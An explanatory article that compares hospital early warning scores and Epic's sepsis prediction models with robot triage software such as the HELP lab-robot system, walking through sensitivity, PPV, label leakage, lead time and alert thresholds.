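# What hospital early warning scores and sepsis alerts teach about robot triage

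## Early warning scores, sepsis models and robot triage software

An early warning score is a number, calculated from a patient's measurements, that estimates the patient's risk of getting worse soon. Hospitals use these scores to decide which patients to see first. When a score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts staff and somebody goes to the bedside. Nurses can work out some scores by hand from a points table. Others come from statistical models that run inside the hospital's record system. Many of these models target sepsis, which is organ damage that results from the body's response to an infection. Delays in treating sepsis raise the risk of death.

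Robot triage software similarly scores or ranks robots by how urgently each needs a human operator, a person who watches several robots, often remotely, and can advise one or take control of it. Hospitals have used and tested their scores on a large scale, while published evidence on robot triage is still limited, so hospitals are a natural source of lessons. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether those lessons apply to robots. Applying them is therefore an inference, which is stronger where evidence from robots supports it.

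### Why hospitals score patients

Ward staff cannot watch every patient all the time. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which defines the UK's standard score, calls for only one set of observations every 12 hours when a patient's readings are all normal. It also cites surveys that link about a third of potentially preventable deaths in the UK to poor monitoring, and it attributes many of the others to a response that came too late or from people without the right skills.

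Scoring can only help if trouble shows up in routine measurements before it becomes an emergency, and there is decent evidence that it does. Around the launch of the first NEWS in 2012, members of the group that developed it tested it and 33 other scores on 198,755 sets of observations from 35,585 admissions to one UK hospital. NEWS was the best at distinguishing patients who, within the next 24 hours, had a cardiac arrest, had an unplanned admission to intensive care or died. This ranking is slightly less convincing because the developers had used the same database when setting the score's weights. But independent groups in Scotland, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands later tested NEWS on their own patients, and it still performed well. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those who arrived with a score of 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 27.6% of those with a score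 of 9 or more.

The main reason for a national score was standardisation rather than accuracy, and the Royal College of Physicians names standardisation as the principle underlying the whole project. British hospitals already had many early warning scores, but these used different inputs and weights, sometimes within one building. A total that meant "send for help" on one ward could mean something milder on the next, and a nurse who changed jobs had to learn the scale again.

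### NEWS2 on one patient

NEWS2, the 2017 revision, uses six measurements that nurses were already taking, plus a question about whether the patient needs extra oxygen. Each reading falls into a band, and each band carries between 0 and 3 points. Consider a patient with a mild fever who is breathing a bit fast:

| Measurement | Reading | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate, per minute | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
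| Oxygen saturation (how fully the blood is loaded with oxygen) | 94% | 94–95 | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (the peak at each heartbeat), mmHg | 105 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse, per minute | 112 | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |
| Temperature, °C | 38.5 | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

A total of 7 falls in the top band, which calls for an urgent or emergency review, even though none of the readings looks dramatic or earns the maximum 3 points. Adding the points is useful because a patient can reach 12 without a single extreme value, and a rule that required one very abnormal reading would miss that patient.

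If the pulse in this example were 110 instead of 112, it would earn 1 point and the total would drop to 6, which calls for a lower level of response. If the patient needed extra oxygen to hold the same 94%, the total would rise by 2, to 9, because the same saturation is less reassuring when it depends on extra oxygen. New confusion would add 3. If chronic lung disease left too much carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, a doctor could switch the chart to an oxygen scale with a lower target. On that scale, 94% on air earns no points and the total would be 6. Even this simple score therefore can't be interpreted properly without some knowledge of the patient.

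A committee set the weights by comparing those in existing scores, adjusting them on clinical opinion, and checking the result against the hospital database. The score is not for children under 16 or pregnant women, whose bodies react differently to acute illness, and it may be misleading for patients with spinal cord injuries. A worried nurse can also overrule it, because the Royal College of Physicians wants any concern about a patient to prompt an urgent review, whatever the total.

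### Epic's sepsis models

Anyone can check the arithmetic above, since the points table is public and free to copy. Many American hospitals instead use a sepsis model owned by Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record software. Epic released the model in 2018 and a rebuilt version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the rebuilt version at four US health systems. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the rebuilt version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

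Both versions give each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recompute it every 15 minutes from the health record. At the University of Michigan, the median patient received 93 scores in one visit. The scoring doesn't require a nurse to do a round, but it depends on what is already in the record. Before the first blood count comes back, the newer model's scores vary so much that Epic advises ignoring those from the first hour.

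The original Epic model was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products and turns the sum into a probability (the penalty keeps the weights small during fitting). Its form is fairly similar to a points table, except that the weights come from past records, whereas a committee chose NEWS2's. The original did poorly when outside researchers tested it. The newer version uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the ones before it. No one could work out its score by hand at the bedside, even with the parameters. Hospitals can retrain the newer version on their own past patients, as all four systems in the study did. Two hospitals running "the Epic model" may therefore be using different parameters, whereas a NEWS2 total of 7 comes from the same table everywhere.

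### Measuring how good a score is

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are real cases: they will develop sepsis, say. A score with a fixed threshold produces this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not a case | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are real cases, here 30 of 125, or 24%. Staff who answer every alert will find about one real case in every four visits and still miss 20 patients.

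People often find the last figure surprisingly low for a test that is "90% specific". The reason is the base rate, the share of all patients who are real cases. With base rate $p$,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}.$$

At $p = 0.05$ this gives 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.095), which is the 24% above. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 6 true alerts and 99 false ones, and the PPV would fall below 6%.

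Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the 50 cases and 950 non-cases form 47,500 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the case has the higher score in about 40,400 of them. Because AUROC measures only how well the score ranks cases above non-cases, it doesn't show how many alerts a ward will get or how many of them will justify a visit to the bedside.

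Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the newer Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases, counting each hospital visit once. At Oregon Health & Science University, where 6.4% of the visits they analysed involved sepsis, specificity was 88%, AUROC 0.85 and PPV 26%, quite close to the made-up example. At MetroHealth in Cleveland the model ranked patients by risk much better, with an AUROC of 0.92 and a specificity of 96%, but its PPV was only 20% because sepsis was rarer there (1.8% of visits).

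Lead time is the time between an alert and the event it warns of. Researchers can compute it only for the cases the system caught, so a system can have a long lead time and still miss many cases. Lead time also depends on which event researchers choose. In Oregon, the median alert came 10.3 hours before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, but only 3.4 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected something, such as an order for antibiotics. A median also doesn't show how much lead times vary. For the middle half of the Oregon cases, the time before the formal criteria ranged from 1.3 to 81 hours.

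### What robot triage software does

A robot that works alone most of the time will still get stuck, drop things or drift towards a mistake. Companies and laboratories would like one person to cover many robots, and that person needs to know which ones to check. A robot may send a help request, or a failure detector, which is software that monitors the robot, may raise an alert when it predicts or detects a failure. Triage software collects these signals across the fleet and ranks the robots in the order they should get attention, or at least flags the ones that need it.

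*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from Shanghai AI Laboratory, in which two people supervise twelve robots doing laboratory chores: putting a beaker in a refrigerator, loading a microplate reader, moving test tubes between racks and placing a stir bar. The robots run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its initial success rates on these tasks were between 20% and 55%. To improve it, the team let the robots try, had a person step in to rescue attempts that went wrong, and trained the model on these recoveries. Each round of training on a task used between 134 and 352 recoveries.

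The Teleoperator stays in one place with a virtual-reality headset and drives whichever robot needs it. This takes skill, such as slowing down as a test tube nears its hole or lifting the gripper a little higher than seems necessary, and Zhai and colleagues say the training takes weeks or even months. The Floor Operator watches the robots on site and carries a small Bluetooth keyboard that can force any of them to stop and wait for a human. The Floor Operator also resets the objects between attempts, often in arrangements known to be hard for the model. This division spares the Teleoperator, whose skill is scarce, from walking around and resetting objects.

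Either the Floor Operator, by pressing a key, or a predictive model can start a takeover. At each control step, a central server runs three models for every robot. The first chooses the next few movements, the second outputs 1 or 0 for whether a human should take over now, and the third does the same for whether the task is finished. When a takeover signal arrives, the robot discards its queued movements and stands by. The Teleoperator gets a notification, the robot's camera feed moves to the headset, and human control begins once the link is live. A "finished" signal locks the robot so that the Floor Operator can reach in safely.

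The takeover predictor is a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters. Its positive examples are camera images from the moments when the Floor Operator pressed a key, and its negative examples are images from attempts that were running normally. It therefore learns to predict when this operator would step in, which is related to failure but not the same thing.

How well the predictor does this is unknown, because Zhai and colleagues report no sensitivity, specificity or PPV for it. They also do not report how many takeovers came from the predictor and how many from the keyboard. The robots ended up succeeding in 80% to 95% of attempts, but this is evidence about the training method. In the comparisons that isolate part of the system, both arms had the same two people, the same twelve robots and the same number of human recoveries, and differed in whether the model also trained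 on selected stretches of the robots' own attempts. HELP shows that having two people oversee twelve robots can work in a laboratory, but not how much the predictor contributed.

### What corresponds to what

With HELP as the robot side, the parts line up roughly as follows.

| Hospital | HELP |
|---|---|
| Patient | Robot |
| One hospital stay | One rollout: a single attempt at a task, from start to finish |
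| Vital signs, blood tests, other records | Camera images and the robot's own state |
| Score with a threshold | Takeover predictor's yes-or-no output |
| Nurse who takes observations and can call for help | Floor Operator |
| Doctor or critical care team that responds | Teleoperator |
| Deterioration: cardiac arrest, intensive care, death, onset of sepsis | Failure: a dropped beaker, spilled liquid, a task that runs out of time |
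| Treatment | Human control until the robot has recovered |

Hospitals and robot triage systems each have two roles, someone who notices a problem and someone who intervenes, so pairing the nurse with the operator is incomplete. The Royal College of Physicians wants the team that responds to high scores to prioritize that duty over its other work, and HELP frees its Teleoperator from resets for much the same reason. Both systems also let a person raise the alarm without waiting for the software.

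In both hospitals and robot triage, someone has to decide what counts as a case. In the refrigerator task, Zhai and colleagues chose to count dropping the beaker as a failure, even if the robot picks it up again and finishes the job. A looser rule would give a lower base rate of failure from the same video.

The same accuracy measures apply to robots, with rollouts in place of patients. In HELP's test-tube task, the starting model failed in 65% of attempts and the final one in 5%. If a failure detector had the 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity of the earlier example throughout, about 92% of its alerts would be correct with the starting model but only 24% with the final one, because failures would be rarer. This detector is invented, since nobody has published such figures for HELP's detector.

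The definition of lead time also applies to robot triage, but the times are much shorter. HELP's tasks have limits of between 60 and 200 seconds, so an alert can come at most a couple of minutes before a failure, and the human needs part of that time to put the robot's view on the headset and take control. The predictor's training examples are also tied to the moment of the key press. If it copied the Floor Operator perfectly, it would send its alert only when that person would have pressed the key.

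## What a sepsis score is trained to predict, and what outside testing found

The first version of Epic's sepsis model had much the same problem as HELP's takeover predictor, because its training examples recorded when people had acted. Developers of a sepsis model have to mark which past hospital stays involved sepsis and when it began, and the record often doesn't make either clear. Epic counted a stay as a case if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, senior author of the best-known outside test of the model, gives this account in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In his view, Epic had in effect trained its model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

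### Billing codes and treatment orders

Hospitals use billing codes to get paid, and Singh points out that departments and hospitals use them differently. If staff never recognised a patient's sepsis, the bill probably doesn't mention it, and the patient enters the training data as someone without sepsis. The model is then trained to give low scores to similar patients, whom an alert could help most.

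Dating the onset to the clinician's intervention also causes trouble because the model takes antibiotics as an input, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:05 and orders antibiotics. The order raises the score the next time the model runs, and at 10:15 the score crosses the threshold and the doctor gets an alert. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the alert with the formal onset will credit the model with a correct prediction and a lead time of 45 minutes, although the alert gave the doctor no new information.

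The times in this example are invented, but the sequence is common. Machine-learning researchers call the problem label leakage because the inputs contain traces of the answer. It inflates accuracy on past records without making the model more useful at the bedside.

### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the original model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study used a stricter target than Epic's. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code backed by measurements showing two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ damage within six hours of each other.

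Against this target the AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the published counts give this table:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%). Sepsis occurred in 12% of flagged stays (the PPV), less than double the 6.6% rate across all stays.

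Even the 843 correct alerts overstate what staff would have gained. In 660 of those stays, the patient received antibiotics on time without the alert's help, since the 2021 test left out stays in which a live alert could have reached staff, as Kamran and colleagues mention. The other 183 patients had not received timely antibiotics. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, and staff would have had to look into about 38 alerted stays (6,971 / 183) to find each one. Alerts can also speed up other care, so 183 may slightly undercount the patients they could have helped.

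### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the analysis and tuning a hospital needs to do before going live. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also called the threshold of 6 low. It argued that this score would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. Epic also said that the same 183 patients were people staff might otherwise have missed.

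Staff never saw the alerts in this test, but Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6 for live use, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. A different threshold would not improve the main result, because the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more than 1,709 cases. Retraining the model on local patients might have helped more, but the original version came with fixed weights.

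Epic and the Michigan researchers agree on the figure of 183 patients but disagree about whether it justifies the alerts. That depends on how much work each alert requires. Thirty-eight quick looks at a chart may be reasonable to find one patient whose antibiotics are late, but 38 full bedside assessments would be much harder to justify.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula and its inputs. A hospital could therefore have discovered that antibiotics were among the inputs, but it would have had to test the model on its own patients to find out how much of the accuracy depended on them.

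Singh replied that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, but he considered billing codes imprecise and of little clinical meaning. He also asked people on Twitter to stop "dunking" on the company, because its unusual definition explained the gap, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

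Some evidence supports this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the original model, the top of Epic's range. Dutta and colleagues also tested the rebuilt version against three standard definitions of sepsis, using the same 198,494 hospital encounters and the same model scores each time. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

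A formal definition of sepsis, like billing codes, can be a poor training target. Many models train on Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, which found that the onset time under Sepsis-3 differs from the time when clinicians would start treatment. A model that predicts the Sepsis-3 onset perfectly could therefore still send its alerts at the wrong time.

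### Late alerts in Houston

The score's main weakness in a test at two public hospitals in Houston was timing. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined 145,885 encounters that began in the emergency department in 2023, again with an alert at a score of 6. They counted a patient as having sepsis if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a blood culture (a test that tries to grow bacteria from the blood) and a standard score of organ damage had risen by at least 2 points, and they used the time of that rise as the onset.

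Sepsis occurred in 5,433 encounters and the alert appeared in 7,183, and 2,253 encounters had both. In half of those with both, the alert came after the onset of sepsis, so the median lead time was 0 minutes. The paper's 80% interval runs from 6 hours and 42 minutes late to 12 hours early. Some of the delay may come from the display rather than the score, because the alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart.

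The reported sensitivity of 14.7% needs some unpacking. Ostermayer and colleagues counted an alert as a success only if sepsis began within the following six hours, which happened in 550 encounters. They divided this by 3,730, the sum of those 550 and the 3,180 encounters with sepsis but no alert:

$$\frac{550}{550 + 3{,}180} = 14.7\%, \qquad \frac{550}{5{,}433} = 10.1\%.$$

The first denominator leaves out 1,703 encounters in which the patient had sepsis and staff got an alert, but outside the six-hour window. The paper's table counts these as false alarms in its "not sepsis" column. The second denominator includes them, so the second fraction is the share of all sepsis encounters that had a timely alert. This is a more natural measure, though a little strict, since an alert seven hours early could be useful but still counts as a failure.

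Neither figure is certain, because the paper's timing analysis gives 1,126 encounters with an alert in the six hours before onset, about twice the 550, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even the larger count would be only 21% of the sepsis encounters.

The model did better than a random alert the researchers simulated, with a sensitivity of 14.7% against 1.3% and a PPV of 7.6% against 0.4%. They call the improvement marginal, which seems too harsh given those ratios. Specificity was about 95% for both. When sepsis is rare, any alert that fires for one patient in 20 will have roughly that specificity, so a vendor's claim of 95% is by itself very weak evidence that an alert detects sepsis.

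Staff could see the alerts during this study, which makes the results even harder to interpret. An alert may have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert could have helped create some of the cases that the researchers used to judge it. The orders may also have changed the model's later scores.

### The score before anyone acted

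Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the original model's accuracy came from periods when clinicians already suspected sepsis. They examined 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis stays, the first of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, using each patient's highest score from a shorter period each time.

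| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the formal criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The patients, model and definition of sepsis are the same in every row. Changing the cut-off alone moves the AUROC from excellent to useless, so Epic's choice of definition may not fully explain its better figures. In the last row, the PPV of 5% is almost the same as the base rate of 4.9%, so staff would have found about as many future sepsis cases by picking patients at random.

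According to the University of Michigan's article, the 2021 test had already excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. That is hard to reconcile with these results, because Kamran and colleagues, who include Singh, treat the earlier 0.63 as the counterpart of their 0.62, which still includes such scores.

The fall to 0.47 may have causes other than leaked suspicion. The model has less data earlier in a stay: a median of 22 clinical orders at the time of the first sepsis-related order, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Comparing patients' highest scores probably also lowered the AUROC, because sepsis patients had less time to reach a high score. Half of them met the criteria within 5 hours, while a patient without sepsis who never received any of the four orders could contribute scores from a whole stay, typically several days. An AUROC slightly below 0.5 therefore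 doesn't show that healthier patients had higher risk scores at any given hour.

To separate these causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. It was subject to the same lack of data and the same uneven periods. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so roughly 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 0.06 is the clearest sign that Epic's model relied on clinicians' behaviour. This effect is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but a model that does no better than guessing before clinicians act is of little use for early warning, whatever the reason.

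Test orders seem to have leaked more of doctors' suspicion of sepsis into the scores than treatment did. The AUROC was 0.49 for scores before the first culture or lactate test, and 0.55 for scores before the first antibiotics or fluids. A doctor who orders a blood culture often already strongly suspects sepsis, so removing antibiotics from the inputs might not have fixed the model.

Dutta and colleagues repeated the check on the rebuilt version and concluded that accuracy before treatment had not dropped significantly. This offers limited reassurance for Sepsis-3, the definition used to train that version, because they dated its onset to a culture or antibiotics, so a cut-off at those orders excludes little of the data in the main analysis. A cut-off at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still far better than Kamran and colleagues found for the original.

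### Faster care with a less accurate model

A model can be useful even if it is less accurate than advertised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a commercial model for children at two emergency departments. The evaluation accounted for when alerts reached staff in practice and found lower accuracy than the vendor's figures. The researchers attributed the gap to differences in patients, in how staff work and in how they document care.

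Treatment nevertheless became somewhat faster. When the score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted clinicians to meet and discuss whether the child had sepsis. The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a statistically borderline difference, and the first dose of fluids came about 17 minutes sooner. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance.

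This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the improvement. The share of visits with recorded sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If staff were picking up milder cases, the later group would have looked healthier even without better care. Still, the alert came with a definite next step for staff, which may have mattered as much as the score.

### Operator takeovers as training labels

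HELP's key presses have a similar weakness to Epic's billing codes, because people make them for another purpose. The Floor Operator interrupts robots partly to collect recoveries for training, and Zhai and colleagues want those interruptions to focus on the failures the robots can learn most from. A robot that fails in a familiar way may need a human just as much but get no key press.

The predictor also can't learn from trouble that the operator overlooked. One person watches twelve robots and resets their workspaces, so some failures will probably be noticed late or missed. A late key press trains the predictor on later, more obvious signs. A missed failure produces no positive example, and unless somebody checks the "normal" examples, it may be counted as a negative, as unrecognised sepsis is when billing codes are the label. This is an inference from how the team built the training set,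 without direct evidence from HELP, but the same would hold for any robot fleet that uses past takeovers as labels.

Leakage through the inputs looks like a smaller problem for robots. The Epic model's inputs could include a doctor's order for antibiotics, whereas the takeover predictor learns from images up to the key press, before the Teleoperator has moved anything. Leakage could still happen if the Floor Operator walks towards a struggling robot and appears in its camera view, because the predictor might learn to associate an approaching person with trouble. Testers could check for this by hiding people in the images and seeing whether accuracy drops. They could also follow Kamran and colleagues and measure accuracy only on images from several seconds before the key press.

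Running the predictor live could also distort its later training data. HELP can retrain the predictor as new data arrive, using only takeovers that the Floor Operator starts by hand as positive examples. This keeps the predictor's own false alerts from being counted as examples of real need. But when the predictor stops a robot first, the Floor Operator has no reason to press the key, so new positive examples will come mainly from cases the predictor missed. These are useful for correcting its mistakes, but they are poor evidence of how often robots get into trouble or what that trouble usually looks like.

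HELP already includes a model that could provide a better label. The model, VLAC-CUT, divides video of a rollout into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery. Zhai and colleagues built it from 375,172 marked points in 22,978 recorded episodes, with negative values wherever the robot had left things worse than at the start. They use these divisions to decide which movements the robots should learn from. The same divisions could show where each failed attempt began to go wrong, including attempts that nobody interrupted, and the takeover predictor could train on those earlier moments. Its labels would contain VLAC-CUT's mistakes, but they would no longer depend on where one person happened to be looking.

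### Learning from the results of past help

Another option is to train on whether help did any good. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot that explores tunnels and similar spaces. When the robot gets stuck, a remote operator can place a waypoint on the map for it to head to. At each step, the robot's software either carries on or sends a help request. It learned how to choose from records of 134 simulated missions, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns to prefer actions that earn more reward.

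Ordinary progress earns +1 and a step without progress earns −1. If the robot asks for help, the operator responds and the explored area then grows by $\Delta$, the reward is

$$r = 1 + \frac{10}{1 + e^{-\Delta}},$$

which lies between 6 and 11 for any positive $\Delta$. If the operator responds but the robot makes no progress, the reward is −1. The rule also covers requests that nobody answers. A robot that gets going again by itself earns −1, since it didn't need to ask, while one that stays stuck earns +1. In a dataset of takeovers, that last case would leave no trace, because no human acted.

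Jiang and colleagues also trained the software to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. For the first estimate, they left out periods when the robot was following a human's waypoint, so that the operator's contribution didn't count as the robot's own ability. This is much like excluding sepsis scores calculated after treatment. In use, the robot mostly asked for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone, and in those situations it asked more often when help was likely to work.

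The reward formula's weakness is that it gives full credit for progress after help, even if the robot would have made that progress anyway. Similarly, a patient who improves after antibiotics might have improved without them. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without the operator's waypoint. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with the waypoint, so the help had a real effect overall, although some individual requests may have been credited for progress the help didn't cause.

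Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, in three ten-minute sessions each while also checking photographs of objects it had detected. In one session they got no alerts. In another, a fixed rule sent an alert if the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. In the third, the learned method controlled the alerts. The order of the sessions varied between participants.

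| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned method produced more exploration with fewer interruptions. The third row resembles a PPV, except that an alert counts as correct only if someone responded and the robot then made progress. The larger explored area and lower workload are somewhat more persuasive than the third row, because the training reward directly favoured the outcome that row measures. Recovery after an alert was also slightly faster (11 seconds against 14), but the difference was not statistically significant.

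The study involved one robot at a time and mostly inexperienced operators. It also had no predictor trained on past takeovers, so it can't show that learning from results works better than learning from key presses. The software will also learn to request help less often in situations where operators have rarely managed to free robots, even when the robot is in danger and someone should know.

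## Setting the threshold for an alert

Someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also sends staff to more patients who are fine. Hospitals usually choose the threshold themselves. Michigan Medicine chose 6 for Epic's original model, and Wong and colleagues set a separate threshold for the rebuilt version at each of their four health systems. A good choice depends on facts outside the model, such as how rare real cases are and how much time staff have.

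### Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

As in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, PPV falls when real cases are rare. The effect is easier to work out in your head from the ratio of true to false alerts. Among $n$ patients with base rate $p$, the score flags a share of the $np$ real cases equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the $n(1-p)$ other patients equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the true alerts by the false ones cancels $n$:

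$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}.$$

The first fraction depends only on the patients, and the second only on the score and its threshold. With 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the second fraction is 0.50/0.05, or 10. If half the patients are real cases, staff get ten true alerts for every false one. With the same score and threshold, if 1 patient in 100 is a real case, they get about ten false alerts for every true one.

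Two hospital studies show this. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) checked whether patients at a hospital in Birmingham, England, died or had an unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours of their first NEWS2 score of the day. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested the original NEWS and five other scores against a similar outcome at seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System.

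| | Birmingham, NEWS2 of 5 or more | Yale New Haven, NEWS of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46.2% | 51.5% |
| Specificity | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| Base rate | 0.22% | about 1.1% (calculated from the other figures) |
| PPV | 1.9% | 9.5% |

Sensitivity and specificity are nearly the same in both places, but PPV differs by a factor of five because the base rate does. Part of that gap probably comes from which patients each study included. Pankhurst and colleagues left out scores from patients with a decision not to attempt resuscitation, because those patients rarely go to intensive care. These patients accounted for 943 of the 1,076 deaths outside intensive care. Edelson and colleagues didn't specifically exclude patients receiving palliative care.

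### Weighing missed cases against false alerts

A PPV of 2% may still be acceptable if each check is quick and a missed patient could die. Net benefit puts this judgement into a formula. Suppose staff think a patient is worth checking if the risk is at least $t$. At a risk of exactly $t$ they don't mind either way, so the expected gain from finding a case, $t$ times its value, equals the expected waste, $(1-t)$ times the cost of an unnecessary check. One unnecessary check therefore costs $t/(1-t)$ of what a found case is worth. With TP true alerts and FP false alerts among $n$ patients,

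$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

In the 2021 Michigan test, Epic's original model produced 843 true and 6,128 false alerts over 38,455 stays. If staff would check a patient at 10% risk, each false alert counts as a loss of one-ninth of a found case. The net benefit is then 0.0219 − 0.0177 = 0.0042 per stay, equivalent to finding about 4 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays with no false alerts.

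The net benefit falls to zero when a missed case is 6,128 / 843 ≈ 7.3 times as bad as a false alert. A hospital that puts the ratio lower would do better with no alerts. A ratio of 7.3 corresponds to $t$ = 12%, which is also the model's PPV. The break-even $t$ always equals the PPV, because alerts have a positive net benefit exactly when their PPV is higher than $t$.

A hospital could instead check everybody. Compared with that, the Michigan alerts would miss 1,709 cases but avoid 29,775 unnecessary checks, or about 17.4 per missed case. The alerts are therefore the best of the three options only if a missed case is between 7.3 and 17.4 times as bad as a false alert. This range is fairly narrow, and a score that better distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it would have a wider one.

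Since hospitals disagree about $t$, researchers often plot net benefit over a range of values, a method called decision curve analysis. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* uses it to judge whether a model would be useful in practice. The method is less suited to alerts because it treats every false alert as equally harmful. The fortieth false alert of a shift may keep a nurse away from a seriously ill patient, so a hospital also has to consider the total workload.

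### What happens at each NEWS2 score

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) deals with the cost of false alerts by matching the response to the score:

| NEWS2 score | Observations at least | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every 12 hours | routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | every 4–6 hours | a nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more |
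| 3 points for a single measurement | every hour | the patient's own medical team reviews and decides |
| 5–6 | every hour | urgent assessment by staff competent in acute illness |
| 7 or more | continuously | emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

In a net benefit calculation, each response has its own threshold $t$. A nurse's assessment takes so little time that it is worthwhile even at low risk, while a critical care team has to leave other very ill patients and should come only when the risk is higher.

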